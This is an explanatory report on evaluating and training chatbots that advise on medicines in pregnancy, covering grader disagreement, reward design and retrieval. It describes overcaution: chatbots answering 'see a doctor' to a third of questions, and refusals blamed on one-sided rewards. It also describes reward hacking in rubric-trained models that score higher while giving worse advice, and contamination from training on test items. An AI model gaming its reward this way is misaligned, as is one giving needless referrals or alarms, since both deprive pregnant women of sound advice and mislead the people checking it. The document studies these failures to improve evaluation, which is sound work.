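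### Week, dose and the missing detail

Most questions should state the week of pregnancy, the dose, the illness and whether the woman has already taken the drug. This makes them more realistic and easier to grade. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgments by physicians on a large health benchmark from OpenAI. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement (odds ratio 2.55), while real medical uncertainty made no difference (1.01). But missing context explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so complete questions will help but won't be enough to make graders agree.

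Some questions should still deliberately leave out a detail, because real users leave details out. The reference answer should then ask for the detail or give advice that covers each possibility. Evaluators should score these questions separately and expect more disagreement about them, because on HealthBench physicians disagreed most (30.0%) about replies in the category for seeking context.

### Reference answers that expire

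Each reference answer should record its next review date as well as its country, date and evidence. When a label changes, the evaluator should keep the old answer key and score the chatbot against both versions. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a score fell because the chatbot got worse or because the standard changed.

Old answer keys can be wrong in a more basic way. When Cortico Health Technologies audited its earlier benchmark, its labels disagreed with a reference based on medical literature in 37 of 142 decided cases. The main cause was that the underlying dataset gave every patient with a condition the same severity. A test that gives each drug one label, "safe" or "contraindicated", regardless of the patient would have the same fault. (AI models wrote much of the new reference, including some that the benchmark ranks, and clinicians are still checking it.)

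The company removed cases whose right answer was unclear. This is reasonable for a headline score, but the removed cases were harder. In the audit, 27.0% of model answers to them were unsafe, compared with 14.8% for the cases it kept. Some of the most common questions about medicines in pregnancy, such as those about acetaminophen and antidepressants, are contested. An evaluator should keep contested questions in a separate part of the test and check whether each reply accurately describes the evidence and the disagreement. Scoring these replies as false reassurance or false alarm would mostly measure which side the evaluator took.

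### Repeats and follow-up questions

A chatbot may answer the same question differently on different days. If it gives false reassurance one time in ten, a single run will probably miss the problem. Five runs have a 41% chance of catching it at least once, and 20 runs have an 88% chance. The evaluator should report how often each error occurs across the runs and how many questions produced a dangerous answer at least once.

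Follow-up messages should push the chatbot towards both false reassurance and false alarm. The test should include a user who wants permission to take ibuprofen and another who has read that sertraline causes birth defects and plans to stop taking it tonight. Other users should provide relevant new information, such as an obstetrician's prescription, because otherwise a chatbot that never changes its answer would get full marks.

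Repeated runs and reworded versions of one question are not independent evidence. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* scored 320 test episodes built from 32 scenarios, and based its margins of error on the 32 scenarios. An evaluation of chatbot answers about medicines in pregnancy that asks about 50 situations in 20 ways each produces 1,000 replies but covers only 50 situations.

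Even a large test loses its value if developers train on its questions. Wu and colleagues published 30% of their cases and kept the rest private. They deliberately trained one model on the public cases and gave another the answers in its prompt. Both did almost perfectly on the public cases but not on the private ones, so a gap between the two sets can reveal this kind of cheating.

### When graders disagree about a costly error

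Heavy weights magnify grading mistakes. If a grader misreads two of Bot C's 20 correct warnings as false reassurance, C's error score at 10:1 rises from 12 to 32, whereas wrongly adding two minor false alarms raises it only to 14. Evaluators should therefore spend most of their checking time on the replies that carry the most weight.

In WHBench, the main AI grader and a second one, GPT-5.4, put only 51.6% of replies into the same overall class (Cohen's kappa 0.238), but they ranked the models in nearly the same order (correlation 0.916). The benchmark is therefore better evidence of which models are safer than of any model's harm rate. A hospital or regulator needs that rate to decide whether a chatbot is safe enough.

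Wu and colleagues got much better agreement. The kappa between their AI grader and physicians was 0.804, slightly above the 0.784 between the physicians themselves. One likely reason is that the grader only had to decide whether a reply contained a specific action, because specialists had already rated how harmful each action or omission would be. It is better to ask a grader whether a reply tells the patient not to stop her medicine suddenly than to ask whether the reply is safe.

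The specialists' ratings can still be wrong. Wu and colleagues called an error severe only if all three raters did, and otherwise moved it down a level. This rule prevents one anxious rater from inflating the harm rating, but it also hides dangers that are hard to recognise. If each rater independently had an 80% chance of recognising a severe error, all three would do so only 51% of the time. For pregnancy medicines, a teratology specialist and a specialist in the mother's illness should each be able to send an item back for discussion, because each may see a danger the other overlooks.

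Using several AI graders has a similar drawback. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa had five models score every reply and took the median. Gemma3-27B gave about twice the average score for social harm, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gave 0.40 times the average for factual harm. The median limits the influence of such outliers, but it also leaves out a danger that only two of the five models detect.

Evaluators can check an AI grader against human judgments before relying on it. Ren (2026), in *mamabench and mamaretrieval*, selected the maternal health portion of HealthBench's physician-graded replies for this purpose. The check should count separately how often the grader misses false reassurance and false alarms. A grader that detects only one type of error will overrate chatbots that make the other.

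### Both error rates before any total

A published evaluation should first report the false reassurance rate and the false alarm rate, each with its denominator and margin of error. In MedSafe-Dx, Claude Opus 5.5 missed 1.9% of serious cases and flagged 27.7% of benign ones. GPT-5.2 missed about as many serious cases (2.0%) but flagged 40.4% of benign ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 15.0% and flagged 16.9%. Readers can compare these models without accepting the company's 7:1 ratio, which it describes as provisional.

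For medicines in pregnancy, the evaluator should further split false alarms by whether the treatment is essential or optional, and false reassurance by severity. The same table should include the two comparators, "always avoid" and "always take", so that readers can see if a chatbot barely improves on one of them.

A weighted total makes sense only after that, with the weights set in advance and the mix of questions adjusted to match what women actually ask. Cortico Health Technologies' *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* plots each model's misses against its unnecessary flags and draws lines through points with the same weighted total of errors. An evaluator could also report the ratio of weights at which two chatbots swap ranks. With minor false alarms only, Bot C overtakes Bot B at 2:1 in the original test, but only above about 16:1 with the Norwegian mix of questions.

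## Training and designing answers that are cautious and useful

A cautious answer is useful if the woman knows what to do when she has read it. For a medicine in pregnancy, a full answer has seven parts:

- a direct verdict on this drug at this week of pregnancy
- the size of the risk, next to the baseline risk
- the risk of leaving the illness untreated
- what to do now
- what not to stop suddenly
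- when to get urgent care
- how sure the evidence is

Some questions need only two or three of these. A woman who asks about one acetaminophen tablet for a headache doesn't need a paragraph on untreated illness.

### A reply about sertraline at ten weeks

Suppose a woman writes that she is ten weeks pregnant, takes 50 mg of sertraline a day for depression, feels well and wonders whether to stop. A good reply could read:

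> I'd advise you to keep taking your sertraline for now and not to stop it suddenly, which can cause withdrawal symptoms. Your depression could also return if you stop, especially if it has been severe or has come back several times. About 3 in 100 babies have a major birth defect even when their mothers take no medicine, and strong evidence from decades of research has not shown a higher number with sertraline. We know less about children's later development, but a large study found no added risk after allowing for the mother's illness. If you still take sertraline near the birth, up to 3 in 10 babies are jittery, feed badly or breathe fast. This usually passes within days, though some babies need help. A serious lung problem affects about 3 in 1,000 babies exposed late in pregnancy, compared with 2 in 1,000 others. Your midwife and whoever prescribes your sertraline should know that you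 are pregnant, ideally this week. If you have thoughts of harming yourself, you need emergency help straight away. How many times have you had depression, and do you take any other medicines?

The reply opens with the verdict because a frightened reader may not read further. Its questions can wait until the end because her answers are unlikely to change what she should do today, although her history affects how strong the case is for staying on the drug. Small changes to the reply would turn it into false reassurance or false alarm.

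| Part of the reply | False reassurance | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | "Sertraline is completely safe in pregnancy" | "It's best to avoid antidepressants while pregnant" |
| Size of the risk | Leaves out the newborn symptoms because she is only at ten weeks | Gives the sixfold lung risk from the 2006 warning |
| Untreated illness | Claims that any woman who stops will relapse, so the drug's risks don't matter | Doesn't mention relapse |
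| What to do now | "There's no need to tell anyone" | "Stop until you have seen a psychiatrist" |
| Evidence | "Studies have ruled out long-term effects" | "There isn't enough research to know" |

The reply is also specific to sertraline. Its sentence on birth defects would be slightly too reassuring for paroxetine, because paroxetine's label reports more heart malformations. A developer therefore can't write one good template for all antidepressants and change only the drug name.

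### Training on pairs of examples

Developers usually begin by training a model on examples of good replies. To teach it about both errors, they can write the examples in pairs:

1. Someone writes a pair of questions like those in a good evaluation, such as one from a woman at 24 weeks who takes ibuprofen every day and one from a woman at 24 weeks who has taken a single tablet.
2. Clinicians write a good reply to each question. They also write a falsely reassuring reply to the first and a falsely alarming reply to the second.
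3. The developer trains the model to reproduce the good replies.
4. Further training teaches the model to give each good reply a higher probability than the bad one.
5. The developer tests the model on pairs about drugs that it has not seen in training.

A model trained only on examples of warnings could learn to warn without learning when a warning is needed. Later training may not fix such a gap. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026), one model's initial training examples lacked the procedure for high-risk cases, and neither of two reinforcement learning methods restored it.

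### What a one-sided reward teaches

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several replies to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Over many questions, the model moves towards the kinds of reply that score highest on average.

Suppose many women ask about a long-term treatment and 10% of them should stop taking it. One developer penalises only false reassurance, while another also penalises false alarm. The penalties are invented.

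| Reply | Score if she should come off it | Score if she should stay on it (second developer only) | Average, one-sided reward | Average, two-sided reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep taking it | −10 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Keep taking it and call the prescriber today | −1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | **−0.55** |
| Stop taking it | 0 | −10 | **0** | −9.0 |

A reward that penalizes only false reassurance never penalizes the answer "stop taking it", whatever the drug. Training therefore does not push the model to learn how sertraline differs from isotretinoin, because that knowledge could not raise its score. Gringras suspects that a similar imbalance causes chatbots' refusals.

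Under the two-sided reward, the same information raises the model's reward. If the model can identify a situation in which only 1% of women should stop the drug, the best reply is "keep taking it", with an average reward of −0.1. If 99% should stop, "stop taking it" is best, with the same average reward. The penalties should vary with the drug, as in an evaluation.

Designers can easily make a reward one-sided by accident. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) lists eight safety penalties, including 3.0 for a contraindication, 2.0 for a missed red flag and 1.5 for underrating how severe a case is, but none for overrating severity. Other parts of the reward may discourage exaggeration, but a model trained this way is penalized more for false reassurance than for false alarm.

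*The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) recommends testing how much a model's behaviour depends on the exact weights in its reward. It also warns against expressing absolute exclusions only as large penalties, because a model can learn to violate them when doing so earns enough reward elsewhere. A separate program could instead check every reply and block any that tells a pregnant woman to continue isotretinoin or to stop an antiseizure drug abruptly.

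### Rewards from physicians' rubrics

A program cannot check whether a reply about sertraline is good the way it can check a sum, so developers often use a rubric. The best-known medical rubrics are in OpenAI's HealthBench, which has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria from 262 physicians (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*). A successor from April 2026 uses clinicians' real chats, and at least three physicians judge each example (OpenMFM, *HealthBench Professional*, 2026).

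OpenAI presents both as tests, but a rubric can also supply a training reward. *RubricsTree* (2026), for example, uses the part of HealthBench on which physicians agreed most, including when to refer someone to emergency care and how to respond under uncertainty. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Physicians write criteria for each question and give each one a weight, which is negative for things a reply should avoid.
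2. The model being trained writes several replies to the question.
3. A second model, the grader, decides whether each reply meets each criterion.
4. A program turns these decisions into a score.
5. Training makes replies that beat the average score for that question more likely.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the score is the weight of the good criteria met and the bad ones avoided, divided by the total weight. Suppose the rubric for the sertraline question gives a weight of 5 to telling the woman not to stop suddenly, 3 to mentioning newborn symptoms and −4 to claiming that antidepressants generally cause birth defects. A reply that tells her not to stop suddenly and avoids the claim about birth defects, but leaves out the newborn symptoms, scores (5 + 4)/12, or 0.75.

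The negative criterion penalises false alarms. In the data Mahmoud and colleagues used, every criterion had a positive weight, so a needless warning lowered the score only if it displaced something the rubric rewarded.

In *ClinAlign* (2026), training with rubrics that physicians had corrected produced better models than training with the uncorrected drafts. *Health-SCORE* (2026) saves physicians' time by condensing their specific criteria into general ones. This is riskier for medicines in pregnancy, because a general criterion such as "advises caution" would be right for isotretinoin but wrong for a preventer inhaler.

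### Higher scores, worse answers

A model can learn to score well without giving good advice. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained small models on medical rubrics. The smaller model's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on detailed criteria like those used in training, but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on physicians' criteria, not used in training, for whether the reply got the main decision right.

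The trained model's replies were about four times as long. Its reply to "My baby has a fever" ran to more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including the one against burying the referral in text. But shortening the replies by 42% did not improve the physicians' score, so length was not the main cause.

The more likely cause was that the reward added up the points. The team edited the untrained model's replies and measured how the reward changed. Naming an extra item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it. A model trained this way on pregnancy questions could drop "don't stop your tablets suddenly" and more than make up the lost points by naming another rare side effect.

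The team then grouped the criteria so that a reply earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. Each group also had a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancelled its points. The physicians' score rose from 26.0 to 36.8, still below the untrained model's 54.1, and a reply now lost 5.8 points for the needless test. For the sertraline reply, one group could contain the verdict, the warning against stopping suddenly and the instruction to tell her prescriber. Its failure clauses should cover "completely safe" and "stop today".

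The grader can also introduce errors into training. Mahmoud and colleagues used GPT-4o mini as the grader when training a model in medicine, and checked the criteria it newly marked as met as training went on. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these judgments at first and 65% later. With a better grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake was accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. If a rubric requires "keep taking it and call your prescriber", such a grader may give full credit for "call your prescriber" alone.

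Even with a better grader, judges who had the rubric preferred the trained model's replies, while judges without it preferred the untrained model's and found the trained model's less accurate and less concise. Developers therefore need specialists to read some replies without a rubric.

All of these experiments used fairly small models. OpenAI works on a much larger scale, and physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 sample replies, according to its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). In OpenAI's comparison, GPT-5.5 Instant missed red flags or failed to ask for needed context less often than both older models and physicians who wrote their own replies. The results cover health in general and don't include separate rates for false reassurance and false alarm, or any results for medicines in pregnancy.

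### Safe completions

Older safety training taught models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to want. For GPT-5, OpenAI replaced this with a method based on judging the reply instead, as *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* explains (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025).

In the first stage, the model is given the safety policy and learns to choose between a full answer, a partial answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, one grader scores the reply's safety and another scores its helpfulness, each from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two scores, so a safe but useless reply gets little reward and a clearly unsafe one gets none.

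Human reviewers compared replies from two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their training. They rated 90% of the new version's replies safe and 87% of the old version's. They found the new version's reply more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the old version's in 30%. The test questions were about crime, sexual content, hate speech and private data, where the danger is usually that the user will misuse the answer. For a pregnant woman asking about sertraline, the danger is that the answer is wrong.

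Scoring replies for both safety and helpfulness suits questions about medicines in pregnancy, because "ask your doctor" would no longer get the top score just for being harmless. But the safety score would have to cover harm from false alarm as well as false reassurance. If it measured only harm from taking a drug, "stop your sertraline today" could score 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness, beating a careful referral that scored 1 and 0.4.

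Multiplying the scores also rewards guessing. Suppose a confident answer has a helpfulness of 0.9 and a referral has 0.4. The answer scores higher on average whenever its chance of being safe is above 0.4/0.9, or 44%, because a dangerous mistake scores zero rather than a negative number. A developer training a model on antiseizure drugs would want a much higher threshold, which requires a negative score for dangerous advice.

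### Looking the answer up

A model's training data stops at a certain date, but drug labels keep changing. With retrieval, a program can give the model a current label or a teratology service's fact sheet to answer from. In the Korean test, retrieval removed nearly all of GPT-4o mini's false alarms but introduced a few false reassurances.

The program has to search the right part of the right document. Rayeed and colleagues gave three small models a passage from the FDA label for questions about who should not take a drug. When the label named the condition, accuracy was 55.8%, compared with 40.0% using Wikipedia and research abstracts instead. When it did not, the label passage lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. The "Contraindications" section contained only 2.6% of the facts the team looked for, and the whole label 22.9%. Searching the right section matters even more for pregnancy, because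 US labels put most of the relevant information in a separate Pregnancy subsection.

Finding one relevant passage may not be enough. For example, a passage on NSAIDs that leaves out the 20-week limit could still produce false reassurance. Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *MATRI*, describe a WhatsApp assistant for pregnant women and new mothers in India. They tested its search on 100 questions, each with 6.5 relevant passages on average. With the ranking method they chose, the top five results contained 29% of those passages, and for about a quarter of the questions they contained none.

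*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes a prototype for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that searches 87 guideline documents on an Android phone without an internet connection. Its answers were specific when the documents covered the question and vague when they did not. On average, the retrieved passages did not improve the small model's answers.

A better prompt helped much more. At first, the Zanzibar prototype replied "see a doctor" to about a third of questions. Ren told the model that it was advising a clinician and had to give the first treatment steps before suggesting a referral. The share fell to about 3%, with almost no increase in unsafe answers. Developers of a chatbot for patients can't tell it that the user is a clinician, but they could still tell it to give advice before suggesting a referral.

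Retrieved sources may also be out of date or contradict each other. A search could return both the current American label for ibuprofen and one from 2019 that allows its use until 30 weeks. The program should store each document's country and date, and drop versions that a newer one replaces. When a current label is stricter than a specialist fact sheet, the model should explain the difference instead of choosing whichever passage ranked higher.

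For a combination product, the program should first identify the ingredients from the product list for the user's country, then look up each one and usually base its verdict on the strictest finding. Some arthritis tablets, for example, contain both diclofenac and misoprostol. A search for diclofenac alone would find the NSAID warning from 20 weeks and might suggest that the tablet is acceptable at eight weeks, when the misoprostol could end the pregnancy. A search for a painkiller that combines acetaminophen with ibuprofen might return only the reassuring page on acetaminophen.

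### When the evidence runs out

If a search finds nothing, the model must either answer from memory or abstain, which means declining to judge the risk. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied this choice for drugs that may injure the liver in *Confident but unsupported*. They asked five models about 47 drugs, three times from memory and three times with a packet of research abstracts. When they provided the packet, they told the models to use only that packet and not to treat missing evidence as a sign of low risk.

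For 38 of the drugs, the packet contained no direct evidence of liver injury. When answering from memory, the models abstained on 5.3% (Qwen3.6-35B) to 33.3% (GPT-5.5) of these drugs. With the packet, every model abstained on all of them. However, the prompt required them to abstain and told them how many relevant records there were, so the result shows that they can follow a rule about abstaining, not that they can recognise for themselves when they know too little.

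False reassurance and false alarm both became less common when the models were given the packet. Answering from memory, every model gave some confident low-risk answers about drugs that reference databases list as harmful to the liver. With the packet, four models gave none and the fifth gave one. Two models had also wrongly rated some of the ten harmless control drugs as high-risk from memory, and none did so with the packet. Much of this improvement came from the models answering less often. Each model abstained in 21 of 30 replies about the control drugs.

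Comparing the answers with the reference databases may have overstated the amount of false reassurance. When two experts reviewed 24 of the low-risk answers, one found no inappropriate reassurance and the other found it in three. In one of those three, the expert accepted the low rating but thought the wording was too confident.

When the packet contained direct evidence, no model abstained, but Qwen chose a definite level of risk in only 25.9% of its replies, compared with 88.9% to 100% for the others. A later search found direct evidence for five more drugs, so the packet had covered only 9 of the 14 drugs with such evidence.

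Incomplete search results are a serious problem for a chatbot that advises pregnant women. If the search misses the studies on a well-studied drug, "I have no evidence on this" is a false alarm. Even if the chatbot abstains, the woman has to decide whether to take her next dose. A better rule is to abstain only from the part of the answer that lacks evidence. A chatbot that finds no pregnancy data on a new antiseizure drug can decline to estimate the risk of malformations, but it should still tell her not to stop taking the drug suddenly and to call her epilepsy team that day.

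### Asking, referring and updating

The assistant in India looks for the stage of pregnancy in the user's message, or takes the week from her record if the platform has it. A program for questions about medicines could likewise extract the drug, the dose, the reason for taking it and the week of pregnancy, and ask only for what is missing. However, in a prescription-refill task, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* found that reinforcement learning pushed models towards gathering too few facts and made them worse on high-risk cases. The reward therefore has to favour asking a question when the answer is needed.

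Jha and colleagues also tested how well their system decides who needs care, using 450 messages based on 150 patient profiles in three languages. It missed 11.5% of the cases that needed care and raised a false alarm in 13.3% of the others. It caught 97% of immediate emergencies but only 80% of the cases that needed care the same day. The 80% figure is more relevant here, because a newly pregnant woman on valproate needs a call that same day. A check after the model had written its reply produced 61% of all decisions to refer someone, which is a good argument for having such a check.

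The system does not give prescriptions or doses. This prevents some dangerous advice, but a woman who asks how much acetaminophen she can take gets no answer.

A teratology service is the best place to send a difficult question, but it could not take all of them. If one in ten women who give birth in the United States contacted MotherToBaby, it would receive about 360,000 questions a year, twelve times as many as it does now. A chatbot should reserve these referrals for cases such as exposure to a known teratogen or several drugs with conflicting evidence. It can also summarize the drug, dose and dates for the woman to send, which would save the specialist time.

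Developers also need a way to change the advice quickly when a label changes. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (2026) describes a system in which a language model only extracts the symptoms from a message, and fixed rules decide whether they are an emergency. Clinicians have added 48 rules without changing the model's prompt. A similar system for medicines could have the rule "no NSAIDs from week 30, except low-dose aspirin". When the FDA moved its warning to week 20 in 2020, an editor would have changed one number and rerun the test questions on both sides of the new limit. A phone that works offline, like the ones in Zanzibar, would keep the old rule until someone updated it.

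### PROMPTS in Kenya

PROMPTS, the largest of these services in daily use, grew out of appointment reminders that Jacaranda Health, which works with public clinics in Kenya, sent to pregnant women by text message. The women unexpectedly began to reply with questions. The service once received fewer than 100 questions a day and now gets 15,000, according to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026). It is free, works on any basic phone and covers patients of public clinics in 24 counties.

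According to MIT Solve, a language model based on Google's Gemma sorts the messages and answers common questions automatically. It flags about 7% as potentially urgent, and these go straight to a separate queue, where a nurse can read the woman's earlier questions and call her. Eighteen nurses monitor the service around the clock and check the quality of the automatic answers.

At these rates, about 1,050 messages a day reach the urgent queue, or 58 for each nurse even if all 18 worked every day. False alarms take up the nurses' time, a problem that a chatbot without staff doesn't have. If the system flagged 14% of messages instead of 7%, the queue would double and a woman with heavy bleeding might wait longer.

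The opposite error, treating an urgent message as routine, is harder to see. Javaid Iqbal Sofi, a policy researcher at Virginia Tech, asked NPR who would notice it, and how quickly. If 1 in 100 unflagged messages were urgent, the system would miss about 140 a day. The nurses' checks should catch some of these, but NPR doesn't say how many.

A system that looks for danger signs could be especially likely to miss questions about medicines. "Can I stop my epilepsy tablets now that I'm pregnant?" mentions no symptom, so the system might answer it automatically. A service like PROMPTS could add a short list of drugs and send every message that names one of them to a nurse.

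### Tests on medicines and tests on other questions

Of the systems described here, only the Korean one was tested on questions written specifically about medicines in pregnancy. The evidence for the other measures comes from related or quite different subjects.

| Measure | What researchers tested it on |
|---|---|
| Retrieval | Medicines in pregnancy (Bang and colleagues); diseases that rule out a drug (Rayeed and colleagues) |
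| Sorting urgent from routine messages | Symptoms in pregnancy and after birth (Jha and colleagues) |
| A prompt that requires advice before referral | Midwives' clinical questions (Ren) |
| Required abstention | Drugs and liver injury (Shi and colleagues) |
| Rewards from rubrics | Medical questions in general (*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*; Mahmoud and colleagues) |
| Safe completions | Crime, sexual content, hate speech and private data (Yuan and colleagues) |

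None of these studies trained a model on paired examples about medicines in pregnancy, or used a reward that penalised both false reassurance and false alarm about those medicines. The argument for doing so is based on how rewards are calculated and on what happened when other rewards left something out.
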